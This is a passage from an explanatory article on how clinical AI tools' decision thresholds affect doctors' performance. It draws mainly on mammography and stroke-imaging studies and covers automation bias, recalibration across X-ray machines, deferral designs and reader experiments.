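| Flagged sick patients the doctor acts on | 76 | 80.75 |
| Unflagged sick patients the doctor finds | 10 | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity of doctor and tool together | 86% | about 82% |

Lowering the threshold cuts the tool's misses from 20 to 5, but the doctor's misses rise from 14 to about 18. If f and u had kept their values from setting A, the doctor's recall in setting B would have been about 93%. The fall in f adds 9.5 missed patients, while the fall in u adds only one, because setting B leaves just five sick patients unflagged. With u at 0.30, setting B gives the doctor the same recall as setting A when f is about 0.89, so a drop of six percentage points in the doctor's response to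 correct flags cancels the benefit of a 15-point gain in the tool's recall.

Part of the fall in f would happen even if the flags didn't influence the doctor, because the lower threshold adds harder cases to the flagged group. Suppose she finds some of the 20 sick patients who are not flagged at setting A: 8.5 of the 15 who would be flagged at setting B, and 1.5 of the other five. If the new flags changed nothing, she would act on 84.5 of the 95 sick patients flagged at setting B, so f would be 0.89, the break-even value. If f is lower than that, she is missing patients at setting B whom she would have found at setting A.

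Strigini and colleagues also point out that even a tool that flagged every sick patient would bring the combined sensitivity only to f. With f at 0.85, that is slightly lower than the combined sensitivity at setting A in the table.

Measured values of f vary. *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes 201 cancers from the CADET II trial of mammography software. A single reader using the software recalled 160 of them and ignored correct marks on 16, so f was at most 91%. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) found that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the software's marks.

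The false-alarm rate of doctor and tool together has the same form. If g is the chance that she acts on a false flag and v the chance that she acts on a healthy patient without a flag, it is

(1 − specificity) × g + specificity × v

Suppose that g is 0.30 and v is 0.02 at setting A, and that both halve at setting B because the doctor trusts a flag less and the absence of a flag more. She then acts on about 337 healthy patients at setting A and 376 at setting B. Her false alarms rise by only 12% while the tool's quadruple, but with these values setting B still gives her lower recall and more false alarms than setting A.

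### Compliance with flags and reliance on silence

Research on alarms in cockpits and control rooms suggests why f and u might change. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means not acting while it is silent. High compliance raises f and g, and high reliance lowers u and v.

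Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler argue in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012) that a rational operator's compliance would depend only on the positive predictive value, and her reliance only on the negative predictive value. Moving from setting A to setting B lowers the positive predictive value and raises the negative predictive value. A rational doctor should therefore respond less to flags and search less where there are none, so both f and u should fall.

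Experiments support the prediction about compliance. People who have heard many false alarms respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a gauge for failures. One group had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for a group whose alarm was always right. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms. The main harm was the time they spent checking, which a busy clinic may not have.

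The prediction about reliance was less accurate. The alarm in that group never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Their joystick control during silent periods suggests that they kept looking at the gauge anyway. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had found similar evidence when they tracked pilots' eyes during a simulated drone flight (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*).

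Wiczorek and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when the aid produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). When 75% of the red cues were right, the students gave no weight to the green cues, although 90% of those were right. They relied on the green cues when 95% of the red ones were right. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how they responded to the red ones. The students learned the right answer after every image, which counts against an earlier explanation that people notice false alarms more than misses. They may have been more afraid of missing a threat.

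If doctors behaved like these students, the extra false alarms at setting B would make them search unflagged cases harder, and u would rise. Evidence from mammography suggests the opposite. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues report in *Computer Aided Detection* that, in one comparison, readers using the software found 33% of the cancers on unmarked mammograms, while a matched group without it found 54%. The students saw a signal in half of their trials and had immediate feedback, whereas a radiologist in a screening programme sees few cancers and may not learn for years that she missed one. She therefore has little opportunity to discover that the software can miss cancers. The cry-wolf effect on compliance is well supported, at least in the laboratory, but whether u rises or falls probably depends on the circumstances.

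Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe several ways in which a more sensitive tool could cause radiologists to miss cases. Radiologists try to explain why each mark is there, so false marks use up time they need for the rest of the image. They find a correct mark less credible when obviously false ones surround it. A radiologist who knows that the software will also check the image may pass over a borderline case that she would have called back on her own. Only some of these mechanisms fit the usual charge that doctors become complacent, and several could affect a doctor who distrusts the tool. The team presents them as plausible conjectures, and their relative importance is unknown.

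Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which physicians mistook a test's sensitivity for its positive predictive value. A doctor who made this mistake would trust a flag from setting B more than one from setting A, although B's flags are right only a third as often. She would keep f high, but g would be high too.

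A doctor should demand more evidence before acting when a disease is rarer. Signal detection theory calls the amount she demands her criterion. With an action threshold of 10% and a prevalence of 1%, she should act only on findings that multiply the odds of disease by at least 11. If half the patients are sick, she should act unless her findings divide the odds by more than nine. Values of f and u from a case set enriched with cancers may therefore be too high for ordinary practice. How far working radiologists shift their criterion in this way is less certain. Strigini and colleagues warn only that a high proportion of cancers "may well affect" how readers perform in a trial.

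### Combining two judgments

Bayes' rule says how a doctor should combine a flag with her own findings. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more common it is in sick patients than in healthy ones. If the tool's output and the doctor's findings are conditionally independent, their logarithms add up:

log-odds after both = log-odds before + log(tool's likelihood ratio) + log(doctor's likelihood ratio)

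Conditional independence means that once we know whether a patient has the disease, the tool's output does not help predict what the doctor will find. In that case, a doctor who has one probability from her own examination and another from the tool can combine them by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the prevalence, which both probabilities already include.

The rule shows how much a flag should change the strength of evidence the doctor requires from her own examination. The table assumes a prevalence of 1% and an action threshold of 10%.

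| What the tool shows | Probability of disease | Likelihood ratio she needs from her own findings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no tool) | 1% | 11 |
| Flag at setting A | 13.9% | 0.69 |
| No flag at setting A | 0.21% | 52 |
| Flag at setting B | 4.6% | 2.3 |
| No flag at setting B | 0.06% | 176 |

After a flag from setting A, the doctor should act unless her own findings are reassuring. After a flag from setting B, she should act only if she sees something suspicious herself. If setting B raises no flag, she needs very strong evidence to act.

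A rational doctor can therefore find fewer sick patients with the more sensitive setting. Suppose that her own examination has an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, that its scores for sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, and that it is conditionally independent of the tool. If she follows the table exactly, she finds 42 of the 100 sick patients without the tool (with about 138 false alarms), 74 with setting A (about 117) and 69 with setting B (about 155). Her f falls from 0.88 at setting A to 0.72 at setting B, and her u falls from 0.16 to 0.06. This calculation assumes no fatigue, distrust or complacency. She finds fewer sick patients with setting B because its flags are weaker evidence and her action threshold has not changed.

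### When both judgments come from the same image

When a radiologist and a program read the same mammogram, their errors are not independent. A faint tumour is hard for both to detect, and both may flag the same harmless shadow. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the sum of their two log-likelihood ratios would indicate.

Suppose that doctor and tool are equally accurate, that their scores follow bell curves, and that each score on its own multiplies the odds of disease by 16. The correct calculation divides the summed log-likelihood ratios by 1 + r, where r is the correlation between the two scores among patients with the same true diagnosis. For a patient who starts at 1%:

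| Correlation, r | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 29% |
| 1 | 16 | 14% |

A doctor who ignores a correlation of 0.5 between two readings will be 72% sure of a disease when she should be 29% sure. The same mistake makes her too confident when the readings suggest the patient is healthy. If a patient's risk starts at 10% and two reassuring readings each divide the odds by 16, she will estimate the remaining risk at 0.04% when it is about 0.28%.

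Cases that are hard for both the doctor and the tool also lower u. In a simple example, half of all sick patients are easy to diagnose and half are hard, and the doctor and the tool, working separately, each miss 5% of the easy cases and 35% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same patient in 4% of cases, but they do so in 6.25%. Strigini and colleagues call the difference the covariance, and a positive value means that the tool tends to miss the patients whom the doctor is also likely to miss. The doctor finds 80% of all sick patients on her own but only 69% of those whom the tool misses. A low u therefore doesn't prove that the tool has misled her. To show that, researchers need to compare readers with and without the tool on the same unflagged cases.

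In practice, a tool's errors overlap with the doctor's. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues describe data from a British experiment in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, with and without a commercial program. The program tended to mark the cancers that readers would have recalled anyway and failed to mark most of those they missed unaided, so it helped them less than its sensitivity suggested.

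### Why extra information can hurt a real doctor

A doctor who reasoned perfectly would never do worse, on average, for having an extra piece of information, because she could ignore it whenever using it would not improve the expected outcome. This guarantee does not apply to the move from setting A to setting B, because the new flag replaces the old one instead of adding to it. She would do at least as well with the score as with either flag, since she could work out both flags from the score.

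The guarantee depends on conditions that often don't hold in a clinic. The doctor must know how accurate the tool is on patients like hers and how far its evidence overlaps with her own. Reading its output must take none of her time or attention, and her own examination must be as thorough as it would have been without the tool. A radiologist who skims the unmarked parts of an image misses information that even perfect reasoning cannot recover afterwards.

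Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare real people with a perfect reasoner. Their lower benchmark is the score a person would get by always following either her own judgment or the tool, whichever scores better. The upper benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who chooses between the two case by case, using everything she can see. They divide a real person's shortfall from the upper benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

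Discrimination loss can be serious even when the doctor seems to follow the tool at the right overall rate. Suppose the doctor and the tool disagree about 100 patients, and the tool is right about 60 of them. If she sides with the tool 60 times but picks those cases at random, she will be right about 52 patients on average. Following the tool every time would have made her right about 60. She cannot tell the tool's good advice from its bad, and telling her to trust it more, or less, in general would not solve that problem.

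The framework assumes that the person forms her own opinion before she sees the tool's. It therefore measures how well she chooses between the two opinions, but not any harm the tool does to her own judgment.

### The most accurate tool may not be the best teammate

If the tool's value depends on what it adds to the doctor, improving its average accuracy may be the wrong aim. Strigini and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic figures, in which 90% of cancers in ordinary screening are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. The tool misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. A correct mark from the tool lowers the reader's chance of missing an easy cancer only from 18% to 14%, but it lowers her chance of missing a difficult one from 90% to 40%.

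| | Tool's own sensitivity | Sensitivity of reader and tool together |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 89.6% | 81.1% |
| Tenfold fewer misses on easy cancers | 95.3% | 81.3% |
| Tenfold fewer misses on difficult cancers | 93.3% | 82.9% |

The tool with the highest sensitivity of the three adds almost nothing. The handbook chapter recommends designing software to detect the cancers that readers tend to miss, even if its average sensitivity does not improve, and using that leeway to reduce false marks elsewhere. Lowering one threshold for all cases is less targeted. It adds false alarms, and many of the extra cancers it detects may be ones the reader would have found anyway.

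In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion using a model in which a person either accepts the tool's answer or solves the case herself. A correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake loses β points, and solving the case herself subtracts λ points for effort. If she is right with probability a when she works alone, she should accept the tool's answer whenever its confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). With a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, this threshold is 75%.

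Suppose one tool reports 74% confidence on every case and is right 74% of the time. This is always below the confidence the doctor requires to accept an answer, so she solves every case herself and averages 0.5 points. A second tool is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 50% of the time on the rest, and its confidence scores show which cases are in which half. It is less accurate overall, at 72.5%, but she can accept its answers on the easy half and average 0.7 points. Its errors on the other half don't affect her score because she doesn't use those answers.

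Standard training rewards accuracy on all cases. Bansal and colleagues instead trained classifiers to maximise the expected score of the pair, meaning the classifier and its user. The expected score is calculated from the model's own probabilities, and the realised score from the actual outcomes. On an artificial dataset built to illustrate the problem, the classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the pair's realised score rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The results on real data were mixed. For predicting deaths in hospital, the accuracy of the simpler of their two models fell by 0.4 percentage points and the expected score rose by 0.066, but the realised score fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

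The paper proves that the most accurate classifier is not always the best one for a person to work with, but it is weak evidence about doctors. No people took part, and the simulated user knows when to trust the tool, is equally accurate on every case she solves, and never looks less carefully because the tool is there. Much of the benefit comes from saving her effort, and a missed diagnosis carries the same penalty as a false alarm. When the researchers raised the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 5, the gain in expected score on the hospital data disappeared.

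## Studies that move the threshold on stored cases

Researchers can work out how a threshold would have affected real patients without changing anyone's care. They take an archive of examinations, such as a screening programme's mammograms, in which later records show who had the disease. They run the tool once on every examination and store the scores. Then they apply different thresholds to the scores and, for each one, count the missed diagnoses, false alarms and examinations that a doctor would no longer have to read.

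The method works for both high and low thresholds. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* (2026) describes two commercial tools that found half of the cancers detected at screening while flagging 2% of examinations, few enough for a clinic to offer those women further tests the same day. Other teams look for a threshold below which no radiologist needs to read the mammogram.

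Archives are large and cheap to study, and in many of them disease is as common as in ordinary practice, but they may still contain few cancers. Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020) studied 9,581 examinations, with 68 screen-detected cancers, in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*. If a threshold missed none of 68 cancers, its true miss rate could still be as high as 4.3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The recorded outcomes are also incomplete. If a tool flags a woman whom the radiologists cleared, she had no biopsy at the time, so the flag counts as a false alarm unless cancer is diagnosed during follow-up.

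### A rule-out threshold for 114,229 mammograms

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) give the fullest published set of counts in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They scored 114,229 screening mammograms from one American centre with Mirai, an open-source neural network that estimates the risk of breast cancer over the next year. Women were diagnosed with cancer within 12 months of 864 examinations (0.76%). Radiologists had recalled 716 of these women and missed 148.

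In the simulated design, radiologists do not read mammograms that score at or below the threshold. They had already missed some of the cancers in those mammograms, so the team counts as losses only the cancers that the radiologists had recalled. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of the cancers missed in the remaining mammograms that radiologists would have to start finding to keep the total number of missed cancers the same.

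| Threshold | Mammograms ruled out | Cancers among them | Cancers lost (radiologists had recalled them) | False recalls avoided | Other misses to recover to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11,287 (10%) | 3 | 2 | 593 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 2,444 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 63,927 (56%) | 123 | 75 | 4,109 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 5,803 | impossible |
| 0.50 | 107,506 (94%) | 475 | 344 | 8,128 | impossible |

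The paper compares two ways of choosing a threshold. The first maximises the Youden index, which gives a threshold of 0.20, with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 75%. The abstract calls this "mathematically optimal", but at this prevalence it gives one missed cancer the same weight as 131 false alarms. A false alarm here is only a healthy woman's mammogram that a radiologist still has to read. The centre's radiologists read about 160 mammograms for every cancer they found, so if the centre thought finding a cancer was worth only 131 readings, it would have no reason to screen.

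The second way is to find the highest threshold at which the total number of missed cancers does not rise. This is possible only if radiologists read the remaining mammograms better than before, perhaps because they have fewer to read and a larger share of them show cancer. Bernstein and colleagues assumed in turn that radiologists would find 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the cancers they used to miss in this group. With 30%, they would find about 39 more at a threshold of 0.05, enough to make up for the 30 lost, and the centre could stop reading 36% of its mammograms. With 10%, the limit falls to 21%, and with 70% it rises to 53%. The limit therefore depends heavily on a figure that the team says it made up for illustration. Above a threshold of 0.11, no improvement in reading could make up for the losses.

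Bernstein and colleagues recommend no particular threshold. They suggest that, once a reader study has measured how many extra cancers radiologists find, a regulator could require a threshold at which misses do not rise. They prefer this to expected utility because the relative harms are hard to define and justify. But their rule also rests on a judgement about those harms, namely that no amount of saved work is worth one extra missed cancer. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 would miss 111 more of the cancers that radiologists had caught, while saving about 400 readings and 30 false recalls for each extra cancer missed. A programme with a long backlog might accept that exchange.

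The share of cancers missed varies widely between tools and archives. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, a commentary by Yao and Chae (2026), describes a study of 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations in which triage by a commercial tool would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. At a similar reduction in reading, Mirai would miss about 17% of the cancers that radiologists had caught. The two figures are not strictly comparable. Two radiologists read each examination in Norway, so a 70% cut in readings need not leave 70% of women without a human reader. Mirai also predicts future risk, whereas the tool in the Norwegian study is built to find cancers.

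In France, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms the first has cleared. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* (2026) that a tool rated 76.6% of 55,589 French mammograms low-risk. Only one of the 12 cancers found through additional recalls was in the low-risk group.

### How published studies choose a threshold

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reviewed 26 studies and could reconstruct the full counts for nine, which included 5,550 cancers. The summary sensitivity was 73.3% (95% confidence interval 64.5% to 80.6%) at a specificity of 92.4% (86.8% to 95.8%). The AI tools missed about one cancer in four at the thresholds the studies had chosen.

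Three of the nine studies matched the tool's specificity to a radiologist's, setting the threshold so that both flagged the same share of healthy women, and then compared sensitivities. This makes the comparison fair, but the resulting threshold may not suit a tool used as a second reader or for triage. Two studies chose the threshold that maximised the Youden index on the same cases they used to report performance. The other four used a threshold recommended by the vendor or built into the model.

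The summary figures therefore don't describe any one tool at any one threshold, and the reviewers call them "the average of nine different questions". Studies with higher sensitivity tended to have lower specificity, as would be expected if their thresholds differed. The reviewers declined to average the workload savings because the saving depends on the chosen threshold. They report that, in a Swedish series of 429 interval cancers (cancers that surface between screening rounds), a tool could have prevented an estimated 19.3% of such cancers with a threshold that recalled 10% of women, but 11.2% with one that recalled 4%.

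Choosing a threshold on the same cases used to test a tool makes the tool look better than it is, because the threshold that scores best on those cases does so partly by chance. Settings A and B from the 10,000-patient cohort both have a true Youden index of 0.75. Suppose a researcher tests them on 25 sick patients and thousands of healthy ones. By chance, a few more or a few fewer of the 25 than expected will score between the two thresholds, making one setting look better than the other. If she reports the higher index, it will average about 0.78 instead of 0.75. The exaggeration is larger with dozens of thresholds to choose from and smaller with more sick patients. Bernstein and colleagues also chose and assessed their thresholds on the same mammograms, but with 864 cancers the effect should be small.

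Choosing the threshold on one set of patients and measuring performance on another avoids the inflated results that come from using the same patients for both. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, did this for Google's mammography tool. They set a threshold for each of five British screening services using earlier data from other women, then tested the tool on 115,973 women. The tool's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low because the team counted every cancer that surfaced within 39 months. Testing on separate patients does not guarantee that the threshold will suit another hospital, or the same hospital a few years later.

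### Why thresholds fail to carry over

De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran the commercial tool Mia on 55,916 archived screens from a service in Grampian, Scotland, which had recalled 5.0% of the women. At the vendor's threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7%. It still ranked the women well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. But nobody had evaluated it on images from the service's model of X-ray machine, and its scores were too high for the threshold.

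The vendor then used part of the archive to set a local threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted recalls by month, they found a sudden jump on four of the five machines, at a different date for each. The dates matched an upgrade of the machines' own software. The tool's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. The tool had not changed, and the first human reader's accuracy did not fall.

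The likely cause is a change in the images. A machine that sharpens edges or changes the contrast can raise or lower every patient's score, which changes the share of patients above the old threshold even if their ranking stays the same. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines, which is most of those in the British screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, processing settings and dose levels. The audit did not test how these differences affect any tool.

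Scores can differ between machines even within one programme. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied a single threshold to an AI tool's scores for 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. The tool flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE machines and 5.0% from Philips machines. It missed 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on the Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE. Differences in age and breast density did not explain the lower Philips scores.

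Setting a separate threshold for each make of machine reduced the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of screen-detected cancers found from 99 to 101. The team chose these thresholds using the Youden index on the same mammograms used for testing, so the index could not have fallen for any machine, and part of the improvement may be luck. On the Philips images, sensitivity was only 77.1%, compared with 94.3% for the two radiologists and their consensus conference. Blum and colleagues suggest that clinics may have to do without the tool on some machines, because changing the threshold cannot make up for poorer ranking of the images.

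The same threshold would also produce a different recall rate in a clinic with a different mix of patients. In the British data, Google's tool recalled 7.1% of women attending for the first time, while human readers recalled 11.8%, but the tool recalled more than the readers did among women who had attended before. It also tended to overestimate risk somewhat in Asian women and in women aged 50 to 59. Developers rarely publish the figures a clinic would need to predict how its recall rate would change. Only 7 of the 26 studies in the ten-year review reported performance separately by breast density, although dense tissue can hide a tumour.

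### Recalibrating a tool for one clinic

Clinics usually start by running the tool on their own recent patients, with its output hidden from the doctors. Staff then choose a new threshold using some of these cases and check it on the rest. In Grampian, the vendor received 16,204 screens, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, and later 35 more cancer cases from after an upgrade to the machines' software. It set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 and 0.4319. On the 45,444 screens it had not used, the recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%.

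With the new thresholds, the tool made about 16,000 fewer recalls, but it found 277 of the 303 screen-detected cancers instead of 298. The first human reader found fewer cancers (261) but recalled 5.4% of women, less than half as many as the recalibrated tool.

Confirmed outcomes take years to collect, so a clinic may have to set its first threshold using recall rates. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's tool silently at two London services in late 2023 and early 2024, with thresholds based on data from about eight years earlier. After two weeks it was recalling 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team wanted the tool to recall at most two percentage points more than the first reader, so they raised the thresholds. Recall fell to 6.7% at one service, which met the target, but only to 10.0% at the other, where the first reader recalled 4.7%.

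Setting the threshold to match a recall rate is quick but can mislead. If more women have cancer this year, recalls ought to rise, and a clinic that raises the threshold to bring them back down will miss some of the extra cancers. If a new machine makes cancers harder for the tool to detect, the recall rate may look normal while sensitivity drops.

Moving the threshold does not correct the predicted probabilities, so a tool that displays them needs a further correction. The simplest one adds a constant to every patient's log-odds so that the average prediction equals the local prevalence. A fuller one also multiplies the log-odds by a factor, which corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Both require data from patients with known outcomes.

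Ciurescu and colleagues want programmes to treat this as permanent work. They propose that staff test every new version of the tool on a fixed set of local cases with confirmed outcomes before using it. They also propose monitoring the scores continuously, which can reveal a shift within weeks. De Vries and colleagues doubt that many centres have the data or expertise to adjust thresholds themselves, and suggest a national framework.

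### Simulated deferral and the unchanged doctor

Some designs use two thresholds. They accept the tool's result when its score is very low or very high and leave the cases in between to a doctor. Researchers call this deferral or selective prediction. The best-known example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google described in 2023 in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC is trained on the diagnostic tool's score, the doctor's recorded verdict and the true outcome for each past patient, and does not analyse images. It estimates at which scores the doctor was more reliable than the tool and refers new patients with those scores to a doctor.

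On archived British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than two readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial tools tested.

Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* (2022) describes a German simulation on nearly 1.2 million mammograms, in which a tool reported the examinations most likely to be normal and referred others to radiologists. Later studies have reported similar savings in workload. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* (2025) covers a Dutch simulation in which the tool decided only when its confidence was high. This cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection. The team had set the thresholds on one half of the data and tested them on the other. In a Danish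 simulation described in RSNA's *AI as a Second Reader in Mammography* (2025), replacing the second reader with the tool cut workload by 48.7% but slightly lowered sensitivity. Letting the tool decide the low-risk and high-risk cases cut workload by 49.7% and slightly increased cancer detection.

These simulations usually reuse the doctor's archived verdict, on the assumption that she would have given the same one under deferral. But she gave it while reading every patient, most of them healthy. Under deferral she would see only the cases the tool could not settle and would know why she was seeing them, and a larger share of them would have cancer. The Dutch team found that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the tool was uncertain about. Bernstein and colleagues cite evidence that readers call more images abnormal when disease is more common, which would mean fewer missed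 cancers and more false alarms.

Small changes in the radiologists' behaviour would alter the conclusions. With a Mirai threshold of 0.05, the radiologists detect 84% of the cancers among the mammograms they still read, according to their archived verdicts. A rise of about four percentage points in that share would cancel the loss of the 30 cancers that the tool ruled out, and a fall of about four points would double the loss.

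A large improvement may not be possible, since many missed cancers were not visible on the mammogram. When the Grampian readers looked back at earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, they saw a lesion in 17 of 82 cases, or about 21%. Radiologists would have to recover slightly more than that, 23%, at a threshold of 0.05. The comparison is rough, because British women wait three years between screens, so more of their interval cancers will have started to grow after the mammogram.

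The assumption also affects simulations in which a tool replaces one of two readers. Kelly and colleagues estimated that a human reader paired with Google's tool would flag 231 cancers that two humans had missed and miss 40 that they had flagged. Those counts don't account for arbitration, and the pairing would send 60% more cases to the arbitrators. Some of the 231 cancers were found only years later, so arbitrators looking at the original mammograms might well have rejected the tool's flags.

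One response is to simulate the change in behaviour as well. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (2024) modelled five ways of adding a tool to an Australian programme and explored how automation bias would affect the results. Such a model still needs a figure for how strongly the tool influences readers, which cannot be estimated from archived verdicts. Reader experiments can measure this influence. Live trials, such as one listed by cancer.fr that tested AI rule-out alongside ordinary double reading in 31,301 women, do not need the figure.

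## Reader experiments with correct and incorrect flags

Researchers run reader studies to find out what doctors would decide when using the tool. In these studies, clinicians judge stored cases with and without it. The researchers already know each patient's true diagnosis, so they can count the errors the tool prevents and those it causes.

### How a reader study works

In the standard design, several clinicians read the same cases twice, once with the tool and once without. Comparing each clinician's two readings of the same cases removes much of the variation caused by differences in reader skill and case difficulty. A gap of a few weeks between the readings makes clinicians less likely to remember the cases. In a crossover study, the researchers also vary the order, so that clinicians read some cases first with the tool and others first without it. If every clinician used the tool in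 the second session, the effect of practice could look like a benefit of the tool.

Five readers who each judge 250 cases produce 1,250 judgments, but one unusual reader among the five can still shift the average.

Some teams test a real tool and study the errors it happens to make. Others use a sham tool, writing the output themselves and deciding in advance which cases it will get wrong. This gives them enough wrong flags to study, but a sham tool often has a higher error rate than a commercial product.

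Reader studies differ from clinical practice in ways that can change the result. Most include a higher proportion of cases with disease, so readers come to expect it and a larger share of the flags are correct. Readers' answers don't affect patients' care. Readers also know that someone is checking their answers, and they may search harder than they would at the end of a long shift. They often lack the patient's symptoms and earlier scans. The difference in error rates between reading with and without the tool is more trustworthy than either rate alone, because both readings share these conditions. But that difference may still not apply in a clinic where most flags are false.

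### A sensitive tool for small strokes

The best recent evidence for a low threshold comes from a Korean hospital. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial program that marks possible strokes on a type of MRI scan where fresh strokes appear bright. One author works for JLK, which makes the program.

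The team chose 250 patients, 170 with a stroke and 80 whose stroke-like symptoms had left no visible damage. It picked 130 of the strokes because they were hard to see. These strokes were either smaller than 0.5 millilitres and at the back of the brain, or smaller than 1 millilitre, further forward and less than three hours old. On its own, the program had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 50.0%, so it incorrectly flagged half of the patients without a stroke.

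Five readers, four of them trainees, judged every scan with and without the marks. With the marks, their average sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and their specificity fell from 88.8% to 84.0%. The average reader found 27 more strokes and raised four more false alarms. All five had found the 40 larger strokes without the marks, so the gain came entirely from the small ones.

The program flagged 160 of the 170 strokes and the average reader found 154, so the average reader must have acted on at least 90% of the correct flags. Readers also rejected most of the incorrect flags, which led to a false alarm in 4 to 11 of the 42 cases that had them, depending on the reader. About 40% of the incorrect flags in the hospital's full set of scans came from distortions where the brain meets bone or air, and these rarely misled anyone. The incorrect flags that did mislead readers were mostly in the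 internal capsule and the pons, two deep parts of the brain where small strokes are common. The harm from low specificity therefore depends partly on how plausible the incorrect flags look.

These results would look worse if strokes were less common. Because 68% of the patients had a stroke, 80% of the flagged patients had one. If only 100 of every 1,000 patients had such strokes and readers behaved the same way, they would find 16 more strokes and raise about 43 more false alarms, which is worthwhile at any action threshold below about 27%. But only 17% of the flagged patients would have a stroke, and readers who saw that many false marks might start to ignore the correct ones. Jeong and colleagues mention this risk, but they did not measure how long the readers spent on the marks.

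Experienced doctors would also have less to gain. The readers in the experiment knew nothing about the patients' symptoms, whereas the radiologists who wrote the hospital's original reports had access to the records. Those reports had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 98.6% over all 3,986 patients in the full set. They missed 54 strokes, and the program marked 43 of these. If the radiologists had accepted all 43 marks, their sensitivity across the 3,623 stroke patients would have risen by about one percentage point.

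### A tool set for ordinary screening

A tool with a high threshold can lower the sensitivity of the people who use it. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, collected 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and two radiologists discussed any that either reader had flagged, as in the screening programme. They read the whole set without a tool and again, after a six-week break, with Insight MMG, a commercial program that gave each examination a score up to 100 and marked suspicious places. A score of 40 or more counted as positive, a threshold chosen in earlier work to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening.

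With the program, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had previously missed. Their false recalls fell from 124 to 53.

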